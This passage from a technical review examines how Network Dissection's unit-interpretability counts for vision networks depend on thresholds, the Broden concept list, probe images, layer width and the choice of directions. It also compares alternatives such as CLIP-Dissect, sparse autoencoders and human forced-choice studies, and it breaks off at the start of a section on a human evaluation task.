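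A "low" activation also means different things in different networks. Many layers set negative values to zero, but the DenseNet-161 layer in this study keeps them. Its activations near zero fall in the middle range, where 95% of units have uninformative labels. In the lowest range, which holds the most negative values, only 5% do. The negative activations therefore seem to correspond to particular concepts too, and a method that uses only the top 0.5% of activations leaves them out.

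La Rosa and colleagues don't rank the networks, but their average IoUs show how the activation level can affect the order.

| Activations used | Longest formula | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 1 concept | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Top 0.5% | 3 concepts | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Highest of five ranges | 3 concepts | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Second highest range | 3 concepts | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
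| Lowest range | 3 concepts | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

With formulas of three concepts, the order of the ResNet and the DenseNet depends on the activation level. The ResNet has the higher average IoU on the top 0.5% of activations and the lower one on the highest of the five ranges. AlexNet comes last in every row but the final one. These figures are average IoUs, not numbers of detectors, and those for AlexNet and DenseNet come from only 50 units each. The ranges also cover different shares of the pixels in different networks, which by itself affects the IoU.

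### Checking IoU against other metrics

If both cutoffs are arbitrary, it makes sense to ask whether IoU itself is a good measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics for how well a concept describes a unit. Its two sanity checks start with a unit and its best or correct concept, then damage the concept's labels. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra labels test adds random false labels, doubling the number of labels, which imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a dog unit. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

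To see how a metric can fail, suppose that only 10 of 10,000 images contain a concept, and that a unit responds equally strongly to those 10 and not at all to the rest. Recall is the share of strongly activating images that have the label. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random image with the label activates the unit more than a random image without it, counting ties as half.

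| Labels | Recall | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (10 images) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half missing (5 images) | 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Ten false ones added (20 images) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Recall doesn't change when the label is too broad. AUC hardly changes when half the labels are missing, because the five unlabelled images are so few compared with the thousands that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most failures to this imbalance, which matters here because most concepts are rare.

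The same pattern appeared in real units from vision and language models. A second test measured how well each metric separates correct from incorrect descriptions of units whose role is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. A score of 1 in the last column means every correct description scored above every incorrect one.

| Metric | Units whose score fell with labels missing | Units whose score fell with labels added | Separating correct from incorrect |
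|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% | 0.76 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

IoU is one of only five metrics that pass the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. That supports Network Dissection's use of IoU to choose a label, although they regard passing as necessary but not sufficient, and none of their vision tests used Broden. The tests compared descriptions of single units, so the result doesn't justify the cutoff of 0.04 or any ranking of models.

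Recall's failure is a reason to doubt the human check of Network Dissection's labels, which Oikarinen and colleagues classify as close to recall. Bau and colleagues showed raters only the regions that activated a unit most, so a rater who saw 15 highlighted dogs could accept "animal" as readily as "dog". The 71% of last-layer labels that raters accepted may therefore include some that are too broad.

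Correlation uses the raw activations, with no activation level, and separates correct from incorrect descriptions better than IoU does, even though Oikarinen and colleagues tuned IoU's activation level on a small sample of units in each setting. They suggest that a yes-or-no mask discards useful information and that no single level suits every unit. But removing the activation level is not enough to make a metric good, since AUC and Spearman's correlation don't need one either and both fail. Spearman's correlation does worst because it depends mostly on the order of the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept.

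Correlation also takes more work to compute when the labels aren't already available, because it needs them for a random sample of all images, most of which provide little information about the unit. Taking half the sample from the images that activate the unit most reduces this work, but the score then fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test. Correlation also includes weak activations, which La Rosa and colleagues found to be mostly uninformative.

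Using correlation instead of IoU would remove the activation level but would still leave a cutoff for how good a match must be to count. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid choosing this second cutoff by combining the counts from every possible value. For the total number of detectors, averaging the count over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 gives the same result as adding up the units' IoUs, because a unit with an IoU of 0.13 counts at every cutoff below 0.13 and at none above it. The sum therefore reflects how strong each match is, which carries some information. Mu and Andreas found that, with formulas of up to ten concepts, the ResNet-18 was more accurate on inputs that activated units with a higher IoU, although the correlation was only 0.31. However, a hundred units with an IoU of 0.01 add as much to the sum as ten units with an IoU of 0.10, so a layer can get a good score from many matches that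 are too weak to show what its units do.

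## How the choice of concepts and test images changes the count

With both thresholds fixed, the count in Network Dissection still depends on the list of concepts and the test images. The Broden dataset supplies both, because each concept comes with labelled images.

### What Broden contains

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden from datasets that other researchers had already labelled. Colours are the exception, since a program labelled them.

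| Category | Concepts | Example | Source | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 584 | flower | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Scenes | 468 | street | ADE | 38 |
| Parts | 234 | headboard | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Textures | 47 | swirly | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Materials | 32 | metal | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Colours | 11 | pink | generated | 59,250 |

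They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. Ten images may still be too few for a unit to match the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) report 19,733 images for ADE and 10,103 for Pascal, so object labels come from about 30,000 images. With the usual mask, a concept has to cover at least 0.02% of the pixels in those images to pass the IoU cutoff, which is the area of about six images. An object that appears in only ten images would have to fill about 60% of each one. Objects near the ten-image minimum are therefore on the list but have almost no chance of adding to the count.

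The categories add up to 1,376 concepts, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197 next to the same table and don't explain the difference of 179. No combination of categories adds up to 179, so leaving out whole categories can't account for the difference. The most likely reason is that some words belong to more than one category. "Door", for instance, could name both an object in a room and a part of a car, so it would be counted in two rows of the table but only once in the total.

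Broden's list of concepts is finite, so a unit that matches an unlisted concept is counted as uninterpretable. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit might detect something hard to name, such as the corner of a room, or something narrower than any concept in Broden, such as the leg of a wooden stool. Suppose a unit marks those legs perfectly, and they make up 3% of the pixels labelled "chair". Its IoU for "chair" is 0.03, which is too low for the unit to count as a detector, although a person could easily say what it responds to.

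### Whether Broden favours networks trained on scenes

All 468 of Broden's scene concepts come from ADE, a collection of scene photographs, and so do many of its objects and parts. This could help explain why networks trained on Places get higher counts than networks trained on ImageNet. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) reports that 267 of the 365 classes in Places365 appear on Broden's list, while ImageNet's class names are missing from it. It also reports that some units in the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet network already detect a single class quite accurately. Broden usually has a word for such a unit in a Places network, but often has only a broader word for one in an ImageNet network.

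Leaving out the scene concepts doesn't remove the problem, because the object concepts are also broader than many ImageNet classes. Oikarinen and Weng count 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes. If a layer had a perfect detector for each breed, and all the breeds were equally common in Broden, each detector would cover less than 1% of the pixels labelled "dog", so none would count as a dog detector. Real units for a breed probably respond to similar dogs too, so some would count, but together they would add only one unique detector, while a Places network with units for stoves, sinks and beds would add one for each.

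There may also be a real difference, since detecting objects helps a network recognise scenes. Zhou and colleagues' retraining experiments show that the training data affects the count within a single architecture. When they retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places, the number of unique object detectors fell at first and then kept rising. When they retrained a Places AlexNet on ImageNet, the number slowly dropped. But they counted detectors using Broden throughout, so when the count rose, the units may have become easier to understand or may just have matched Broden's concepts more closely.

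A researcher could separate the two explanations by scoring both networks with two concept sets of similar size and detail, one drawn from scene photographs and the other from photographs of single objects. Both networks would need the same architecture and number of units. If the Places network led on both sets, the choice of concepts would be unlikely to explain its lead. If each network led on the set that resembled its training data, the count would mostly reflect that resemblance. The researcher could also ask people to describe randomly chosen units in their own words, which requires no concept list.

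### One network, two sets of test images

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of the probe images by running Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with the ADE images in Broden and once with the Pascal images. In the last convolutional layer, 123 units passed the 0.04 cutoff both times. About half of these units got very different labels in the two runs (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix).

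| Unit | Label with ADE | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Some of these pairs are close in meaning, and "runway" and "airplane" at least tend to appear together. The others would lead a person to quite different beliefs about the unit. The count also changes. In the full list of labels from Ramaswamy and colleagues, the same 123 units cover at least 57 different concepts with ADE but only 45 with Pascal, so ADE gives about a quarter more. These counts leave out every unit that passed with only one set of images.

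A polysemantic unit could explain a pair such as "pool table" and "horse" if it responds to both and each dataset contains mostly one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both labels. That check is weaker than it looks because a concept can also score low when it is rare in the images. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE images. If they fill a tenth of each picture they appear in, they cover 0.05% of the pixels in ADE, and a unit with an ordinary mask has to mark more than 40% of that area to score above 0.04. A unit that responds to some dogs and to something more common could easily score below that for dogs.

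The problem also affects methods that look at a whole layer instead of single units. Ramaswamy and colleagues used TCAV, which finds a direction in a layer's activation space for each concept, and compared the directions it found using each of the two sets of images. Over 32 fairly common concepts, the average cosine similarity was only 0.078, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Yet the directions separated images with and without the concept well in both datasets.

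Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data. That makes sense for explaining one model, but it makes ranking several difficult. If two models have different training data, they need different probe images, and their counts are no longer comparable. Using the same images for both probably favours one of them. To measure the resemblance, Ramaswamy and colleagues used only the probe images to retrain the last layer of the Places365 network to reproduce its original predictions. It reached 75.7% accuracy with ADE and 63.7% with Pascal. ADE is therefore closer to Places365, as we would expect if Broden gives Places networks an advantage, but they didn't run the same test on an ImageNet network.

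### Concepts that are hard to learn or too many to use

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They therefore doubt explanations such as "bathtub" for the class "bathroom", which suggest that the network recognises the bathtub first. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of an ImageNet ResNet-18 and measured its normalized average precision. This score is higher when images with the concept rank above images without it, and it adjusts for how rare the concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the classes of Places365. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than any of the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation, which ranged from "toilet" (39.9%) down to "screen door" (9.6%).

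The comparison is uneven, though. The class scores come from a network trained on 1.6 million images to recognise those classes, while the concept scores come from only a linear classifier trained on far fewer images. Activations that summarise a whole image may also lose information about small objects such as drinking glasses. The low scores therefore don't prove that the network can't detect these concepts. They are still a reason for caution about the label "bathtub" on a unit with an IoU just above 0.04, because the unit may respond to tiles or white surfaces that often appear near bathtubs.

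Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed most of them an image with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These participants ticked the concepts they saw, and each tick changed the scores of four possible classes, one of which was the model's prediction. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

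| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them, and their predictions were barely better than with example images. Most people (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. These results concern explanations of single predictions, so they don't show that a layer with 200 unique detectors is harder to understand than one with 30. Someone studying the layer could look at a few units at a time. But ranking models by their number of unique detectors assumes that every additional concept helps, and these results undermine that assumption.

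### Replacing the fixed list

CLIP-Dissect, the method that Oikarinen and Weng introduced, needs no labelled images. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to turn both into lists of numbers, so that an image and a fitting text get similar lists. The researcher supplies any set of images and any list of words, and the method then works in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to compute how well every word fits every image.
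2. Run the images through the network under study and record each unit's average activation on each image.
3. Give each unit the word that best fits the images that activate it most, compared with how well the word fits the images for other units.

In its basic form, the score of a word $t$ for unit $k$ is

$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that activate the unit most, $p(t \mid B_k)$ is the probability, according to CLIP, that the word fits all of them, and $p(t)$ is the average of that probability over all the units in the layer. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second term counts. That term lowers the score of vague words that would fit almost any unit. The version that Oikarinen and Weng prefer uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to those further down.

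CLIP-Dissect mostly used the 20,000 most common English words as its concepts. With CLIP, a concept doesn't have to appear in the test images. When the test images came from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs, the method still found the correct breed for 46 of the 118 dog units in the final layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Network Dissection could not do this, because the IoU of a concept that is absent from the images is always 0.

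In the final layer, the right label for a unit is the name of its class. Of the 267 units whose Places365 class is on Broden's concept list, Network Dissection gave the exact name for 43.8% and CLIP-Dissect for 58.1%, using the same images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect's accuracy varies with the images. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, it labelled 95.0% of the units correctly using ImageNet's validation images, 70.5% using Broden and 46.2% using CIFAR-100.

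The labels also depend on the word list, which someone has to choose even for an open vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng measured how close the labels were in meaning to the true class names, with 1 as the best possible score. With ImageNet images, the average score was 0.42 for Broden's concepts, 0.53 for 20,000 common words and 0.97 for the class names themselves. A long list makes unique detectors harder to count. Broden merges synonyms, but a list of common words may contain "bus", "buses" and "vehicle", and a researcher has to decide whether three units with those labels match one concept or three.

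Using CLIP to label units introduces its own errors. Oikarinen and Weng describe an early-layer unit that probably detects stripes but got the label "zebra", and another that got "underwater" when "blue" would have been closer. Their method averages each activation map, so it ignores where in the image a unit responds, and it missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. They also warn that the method may not work on specialised images that CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical ones.

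The term $p(t)$ also makes the score less suitable for ranking networks. It is an average over the layer, so a dog unit gets a lower score for "dog" in a layer full of dog units than in a layer where it is the only one. The same unit could therefore pass a cutoff in one network and fail in another. With Oikarinen and Weng's fixed cutoff, 77.8% of the units in the ImageNet ResNet-50 are interpretable, compared with 69.7% in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. This reverses the usual order of the two training sets, but the architectures differ, and the figures are shares of units rather than counts of different concepts. The gap also disappeared when crowd workers rated how well each label fit the unit's top images on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages over five layers of 3.53 for the ResNet-50 and 3.60 for the ResNet-18.

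### Labels that change when the images are resampled

Even an agreed collection of images is only a sample of the images that could have been used. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured how much the units' labels depend on that sample. They made a new set of the same size by drawing images at random from the collection, putting each one back after drawing it, so the new set repeated some images and left out about 37% of them. They did this 100 times and labelled the units with each set. For each unit, they recorded how often the most common label came up and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

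| Method | Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Runs with the most common label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Network Dissection | Labels needed for 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Runs with the most common label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed for 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

The labels of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, are the most stable with Network Dissection but the least stable with CLIP-Dissect. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, has by far the least stable labels with Network Dissection. So stability depends on the method as well as the network. Yan and colleagues tested only one model of each architecture, and they had to adapt Network Dissection for the transformer by placing each token's value at the position of its original patch. A unit could also get the same wrong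 label in all 100 runs, so a stable label isn't necessarily correct.

Their theoretical results help explain why rare concepts are a problem. For IoU, the relevant sample is not the whole collection but the number of images that activate the unit, contain the concept, or both. If there are $n$ of these, then with probability $1-\delta$ the measured IoU is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

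of its true value. To guarantee an error below 0.04 with 95% probability, $n$ has to be about 1,150. For the guarantee to cover all 1,197 concepts at once, it has to be about 3,400. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors are much smaller. Still, the average scene in Broden has only 38 images, and the error that matters is measured against a cutoff of 0.04.

Unstable labels can change the ranking if they are more unstable in some models than in others, because noise tends to raise the count. Each unit's score is the highest of more than a thousand IoUs, and the highest of many noisy values is usually an overestimate, so noisier IoUs let more units pass the cutoff. Noise can also spread units over more concepts. Suppose two models each have 20 units that respond to vehicles. In one model, "car" is clearly the best label for all of them, so they add one concept to the count. In the other,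 "car", "bus", "van" and "truck" have nearly the same IoU and each unit's label depends on chance, so the units may add four. The second model would then rank higher even though its units are no easier to understand.

Yan and colleagues report how often labels change but not how often counts do. Label changes within a layer could partly cancel out in the count, for example if two units swap labels. But resampling one collection shows only the effect of chance, not the larger shift that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between ADE and Pascal. A researcher could check a ranking by scoring every model on the same resampled sets and recording how often each pair of models changes places. This need not add much running time, because the activations are computed only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt with Broden's concepts, 100 resamples added about 30%.

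## How layer width and the choice of directions change the count

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units and ResNet-152's has 2,048. Comparing the two with Network Dissection therefore gives ResNet-152 eight times as many chances to match a concept, regardless of which thresholds, concepts and images are used.

### Eight times as many units

To see how much width can do by itself, suppose that two layers have equally good units. Each unit has a 30% chance of matching a concept, and a unit that matches one is equally likely to match any of 100 concepts. The expected number of different concepts in a layer of $n$ units is then

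$$100\left(1 - (1 - 0.003)^n\right)$$

because 0.003 is the chance that a given unit matches a given concept, and $(1-0.003)^n$ is the chance that none of the $n$ units does. This gives about 54 concepts for 256 units and almost exactly 100 for 2,048 units. The wide layer leads by nearly two to one, although a person who picks a unit at random has the same chance of understanding it in either layer.

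Dividing the number of different concepts by the number of units overcorrects for layer width. The narrow layer then has 21 different concepts per 100 units and the wide one only 4.9, because the number of different concepts levels off as a layer gets wider. Only the share of units that match any concept is the same in both layers, at 30%.

The same thing happens with real networks. The table lists the numbers of object detectors from the workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, with layer width added.

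| Network | Units | Object detectors | Different objects | Share of units that detect an object | Different objects per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 19% | 8.2 |
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 32% | 15.6 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 42% | 3.7 |
| ResNet, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 38% | 4.1 |

The two ResNets rank highest by number of detectors, number of different objects detected and share of units that are detectors, but the two AlexNets rank highest by number of different objects per 100 units. When Zhou and colleagues computed this kind of ratio for all concepts, VGG came first.

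A fairer comparison would draw 256 units at random from the ResNet, count the different objects they detect, and average over many draws. For the ResNet trained on Places, each draw would contain about 97 object detectors. If the layer's 774 detectors were spread evenly over the 84 objects, a draw would cover about 59 objects, well above AlexNet's 40. If one object had nearly all the detectors and the others had one each, a draw would cover about 11. The published totals are compatible with both cases, so they don't show which layer would detect more objects at equal width.

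Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by changing AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers, which normally sit between the last convolutional layer and the class scores, widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and connected each unit's average activation directly to the class scores. After training on Places365, the new network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one, but it had many more detectors and more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it recognise scenes.

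The step from 256 to 768 units also connected the units directly to the class scores, which might by itself make them easier to name. The comparison between 768 and 2,048 units doesn't have this problem, and the number of unique detectors hardly changed between them. Width therefore can't raise the count indefinitely, but the experiment doesn't show how much of ResNet's lead over the standard AlexNet comes from width.

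### Rotating the axes

The count also depends on the choice to score individual units. The units are the axes of the layer's activation space, and a researcher could describe the same activations with other axes. If a layer has one unit for dogs and one for cars, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new axes proportional to "dogs plus cars" and "cars minus dogs". No information is lost, because adding and subtracting the new values recovers the old ones, but the first new axis responds to two unrelated things.

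Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units. When they ran Network Dissection on the rotated layer, it had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Partial versions of the same rotation removed fewer detectors.

The network's ability to tell images apart stayed the same, because the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. To check that a network can also learn from the rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the top ones. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones. Applying ten more random rotations to each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, also lowered the count considerably.

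Bau and colleagues conclude that the units are special. If single units were no different from random combinations of them, as earlier research had suggested, the rotation should have left the count about the same. One likely reason units differ from other directions is that the network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, which gives units a role in the calculation that other directions don't have. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) mentions this as an informal explanation among researchers and offers a more formal argument for it.

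The same result also supports a less favourable reading, that the count measures how well the chosen axes line up with concepts. The rotated layer contains exactly the same information as the original, so the 80% drop can't reflect a difference in what the network has learned. Both readings can be true, but the second is a problem for ranking networks. Suppose two networks represent the same 200 concepts, but one gives each concept its own unit while the other spreads each over many units. The first gets a much higher count. Having one unit per concept helps someone who inspects units one at a time, but it helps much less if they first search for better directions.

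A random rotation is also a weak baseline, because beating it shows only that units match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. Other directions may do better than the units. In the last convolutional layer of their Places365 ResNet-18, Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the 512 units, their own learned directions, and directions from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.

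| Directions | Detectors (IoU above 0.04) | Different concepts (IoU above 0.04) | Detectors, all cutoffs combined | Different concepts, all cutoffs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 414 | 204 | 34.6 | 18.7 |
| Principal components | 180 | 63 | 19.4 | 5.6 |
| Learned directions | 407 | 269 | 50.3 | 37.0 |

The number of different concepts ranges from 63 to 269, even though every row uses the same network. When all cutoffs are combined, the learned directions score higher than the units on both counts, so their matches tend to be stronger. Even a set of 384 learned directions covers 194 concepts, nearly as many as the 512 units cover.

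The method learns two directions for each concept. The decoding direction is used to detect the concept in the activations, and the encoding direction is the direction in which the activations change as the concept gets stronger. Only the decoding directions are counted. The method finds them by grouping the activations of image patches so that each patch belongs to few groups. It also looks for directions where ambiguous concepts coincide with uncertain predictions, which ties the directions to what the network uses.

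Some of the gain may have come from the directions adapting to the kind of image used to score them, since Doumanoglou and colleagues learned them from Broden images, though without the labels. The network's predictions were also slightly less sensitive to changes along the learned directions than along the units, with averages of 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The principal components had the highest sensitivity, 0.74, and the fewest matches. Directions that are easy to name therefore do not always affect predictions the most.

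### Learning more features than there are units

A rotation always produces as many axes as there are units. If the superposition hypothesis is right and a layer represents more concepts than it has units, no rotation can give every concept its own axis. Giving each concept its own direction then requires more directions than units, so the directions can't all be perpendicular.

A sparse autoencoder learns such a set, called a dictionary. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea to research from the 1990s that described natural signals as combinations of a few patterns from a large collection. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe the simplest version. It takes the list of activations $v$ that a layer produces for an image and computes

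$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\top}(v - b)\right), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{dec}^{\top}a + b$$

The first step turns $v$ into a longer list $a$, with one value per feature, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The second step adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value, to get a reconstruction $\hat{v}$. Training adjusts both matrices and the constant $b$ to minimize

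$$\lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the strongest features, for example an average of 20 per image. The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size. For a layer with 768 values, a dictionary four times as wide has 3,072 features.

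Ideally, an image of a parrot on a car will activate one feature for parrots and one for cars, even if the layer has no unit for either. But the training objective only rewards accurate reconstructions from few features, which doesn't guarantee that people can understand those features.

### Whether people understand learned features better

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, studied this question with 481 people, who gave 16,835 responses. In each trial, a person saw nine images that strongly activate a unit or feature, nine contrasting images, and two new images, and had to pick the new image that shared a visual pattern with the first nine. The experiments covered 80 units each from a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, and paired each unit with one learned feature.

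Colin and colleagues extracted the features with non-negative matrix factorization, an older dictionary-learning method that requires the directions and feature values to be non-negative. They chose it over a sparse autoencoder because the activations they studied are also never negative, and because sparse autoencoders are sensitive to their training settings.

People did better with the learned features than with the units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG-16 when people judged the learned features, but this difference didn't appear when they judged the units.

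Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50. They measured how closely each feature lines up with a single unit. For a feature with weights $d$ over $p$ units, the measure is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

A feature's score is 1 if all its weight falls on one unit and 0 if the weight is spread evenly across all units. With four units, a feature split equally between two of them scores 0.59. The features of ResNet-50 were spread over more units than those of VGG-16, so looking at single units puts ResNet-50 at a greater disadvantage.

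This is direct evidence from people that a ranking based on units can miss a difference between models, but it comes from only two convolutional networks. The choice of features may also have favoured the dictionary. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten features from the layer's activations on those images, and tested only the one that was most often the strongest. People therefore saw the most common pattern among the unit's top images, but a full dictionary could contain many features that are harder to recognise.

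Klindt and colleagues also found directions that scored higher than the units, though they used an automated score. Their interpretability index is the average similarity, as judged by another network, between the five images that activate a direction most. They applied it to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The best directions came from K-means, which sorts the activations into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher on average than the 256 units, and higher than a sparse autoencoder's directions (−0.0159 against −0.0188 at best, in arbitrary units). Using 128, 256 or 512 groups made little difference.

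K-means may have an advantage on this index because it groups images that produce similar activations, and such images are likely to look alike. Klindt and colleagues tested the underlying similarity measure against human answers about an ImageNet ResNet-50. The measure predicted those answers moderately well in early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5), and less well in later ones. Klindt and colleagues therefore limited most of their analysis to an early layer, whereas Colin and colleagues found that learned features had their largest advantage in deep layers.

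### A score for single features

Pach and colleagues developed the monosemanticity score, which measures how consistently a feature responds to one kind of thing. They applied it mainly to CLIP's image encoder. They used another vision model, usually DINOv2, to measure the similarity of each pair of images in a large collection. The score is the average of these similarities, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. Suppose two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a ruler has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A feature that responds only to the parrots, and equally to both, scores 0.9. One that responds equally to all three images scores about 0.37.

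To check the score, they showed people the 16 top images for each of two units or features and asked which set had images that looked more alike and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs from 71 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but at least 93% when they differed by more than 0.5. The score therefore separates clear features from unclear ones, but is only slightly better than chance at ordering two features with similar scores. People judged only how alike the top images looked, and were not asked to name the feature or predict its response to a new image.

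In CLIP's last layer, the units have an average score of 0.0135 and barely differ from one another. Features from a dictionary four times as wide average 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the type of autoencoder. Part of this gap probably arises because the score rescales activations so that a unit's lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If a unit has both positive and negative values, ordinary images get weights near the middle of the scale, and thousands of them can outweigh a clear pattern among the top 16. A sparse feature is zero for most images, so they get no weight. The score may therefore understate how well people could understand the units.

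### The cost of a learned dictionary

A dictionary removes the problem of layer width, since researchers can learn the same number of features for every model. But the number they choose also affects the score. The table shows the results for CLIP's last layer with Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained so that the first part of the dictionary can also reconstruct the activations on its own.

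| Dictionary size relative to the layer | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 4 times | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 16 times | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 64 times | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The largest dictionary has the highest-scoring single feature but the lowest average score. That feature's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a feature that responds to only a few nearly identical photographs also scores close to 1. The dictionary has 49,152 features, and about 22 are active per image, so each feature responds on average to only about 22 of every 50,000 images.

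The number of active features matters even more. When Pach and colleagues allowed about 50 features per image, the average score was 0.07 and the reconstruction captured 75% of the variation in the activations. With one feature per image, the average score rose to 0.37, but the reconstruction captured only 31%. A researcher could therefore make a model look more interpretable by describing less of what it represents. Scores from different judging models also aren't comparable, since replacing DINOv2 with CLIP raised the units' average score from 0.0135 to 0.48.

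Even with all these settings fixed, another random seed can produce a different dictionary, because training starts from random weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a workshop paper on this problem by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, "Unstable features, reproducible subspaces". Going by its title, two runs may find much the same part of the activation space but divide it into different features. The same difficulty arose in the rotation experiment, where the count changed with the axes although the layer's information stayed the same. To rank models by learned features, a researcher would need to train several dictionaries per model, with different seeds and sizes, and check whether the gaps between models exceed the gaps between dictionaries of the same model.

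A model with random weights would be a useful addition to such a ranking. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this result for language models. If the same were true of vision models, a high score could come from the dictionary and the images, even if the model had learned nothing.

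## Nine models compared by asking people what a unit responds to

A program computes most of the scores described so far, and people only check a sample of the results. In the forced-choice task, which Colin and colleagues used in 2024 to compare units with learned features, the score comes from people's answers. Participants don't have to name a concept, so the task needs no concept list.

### What a participant sees

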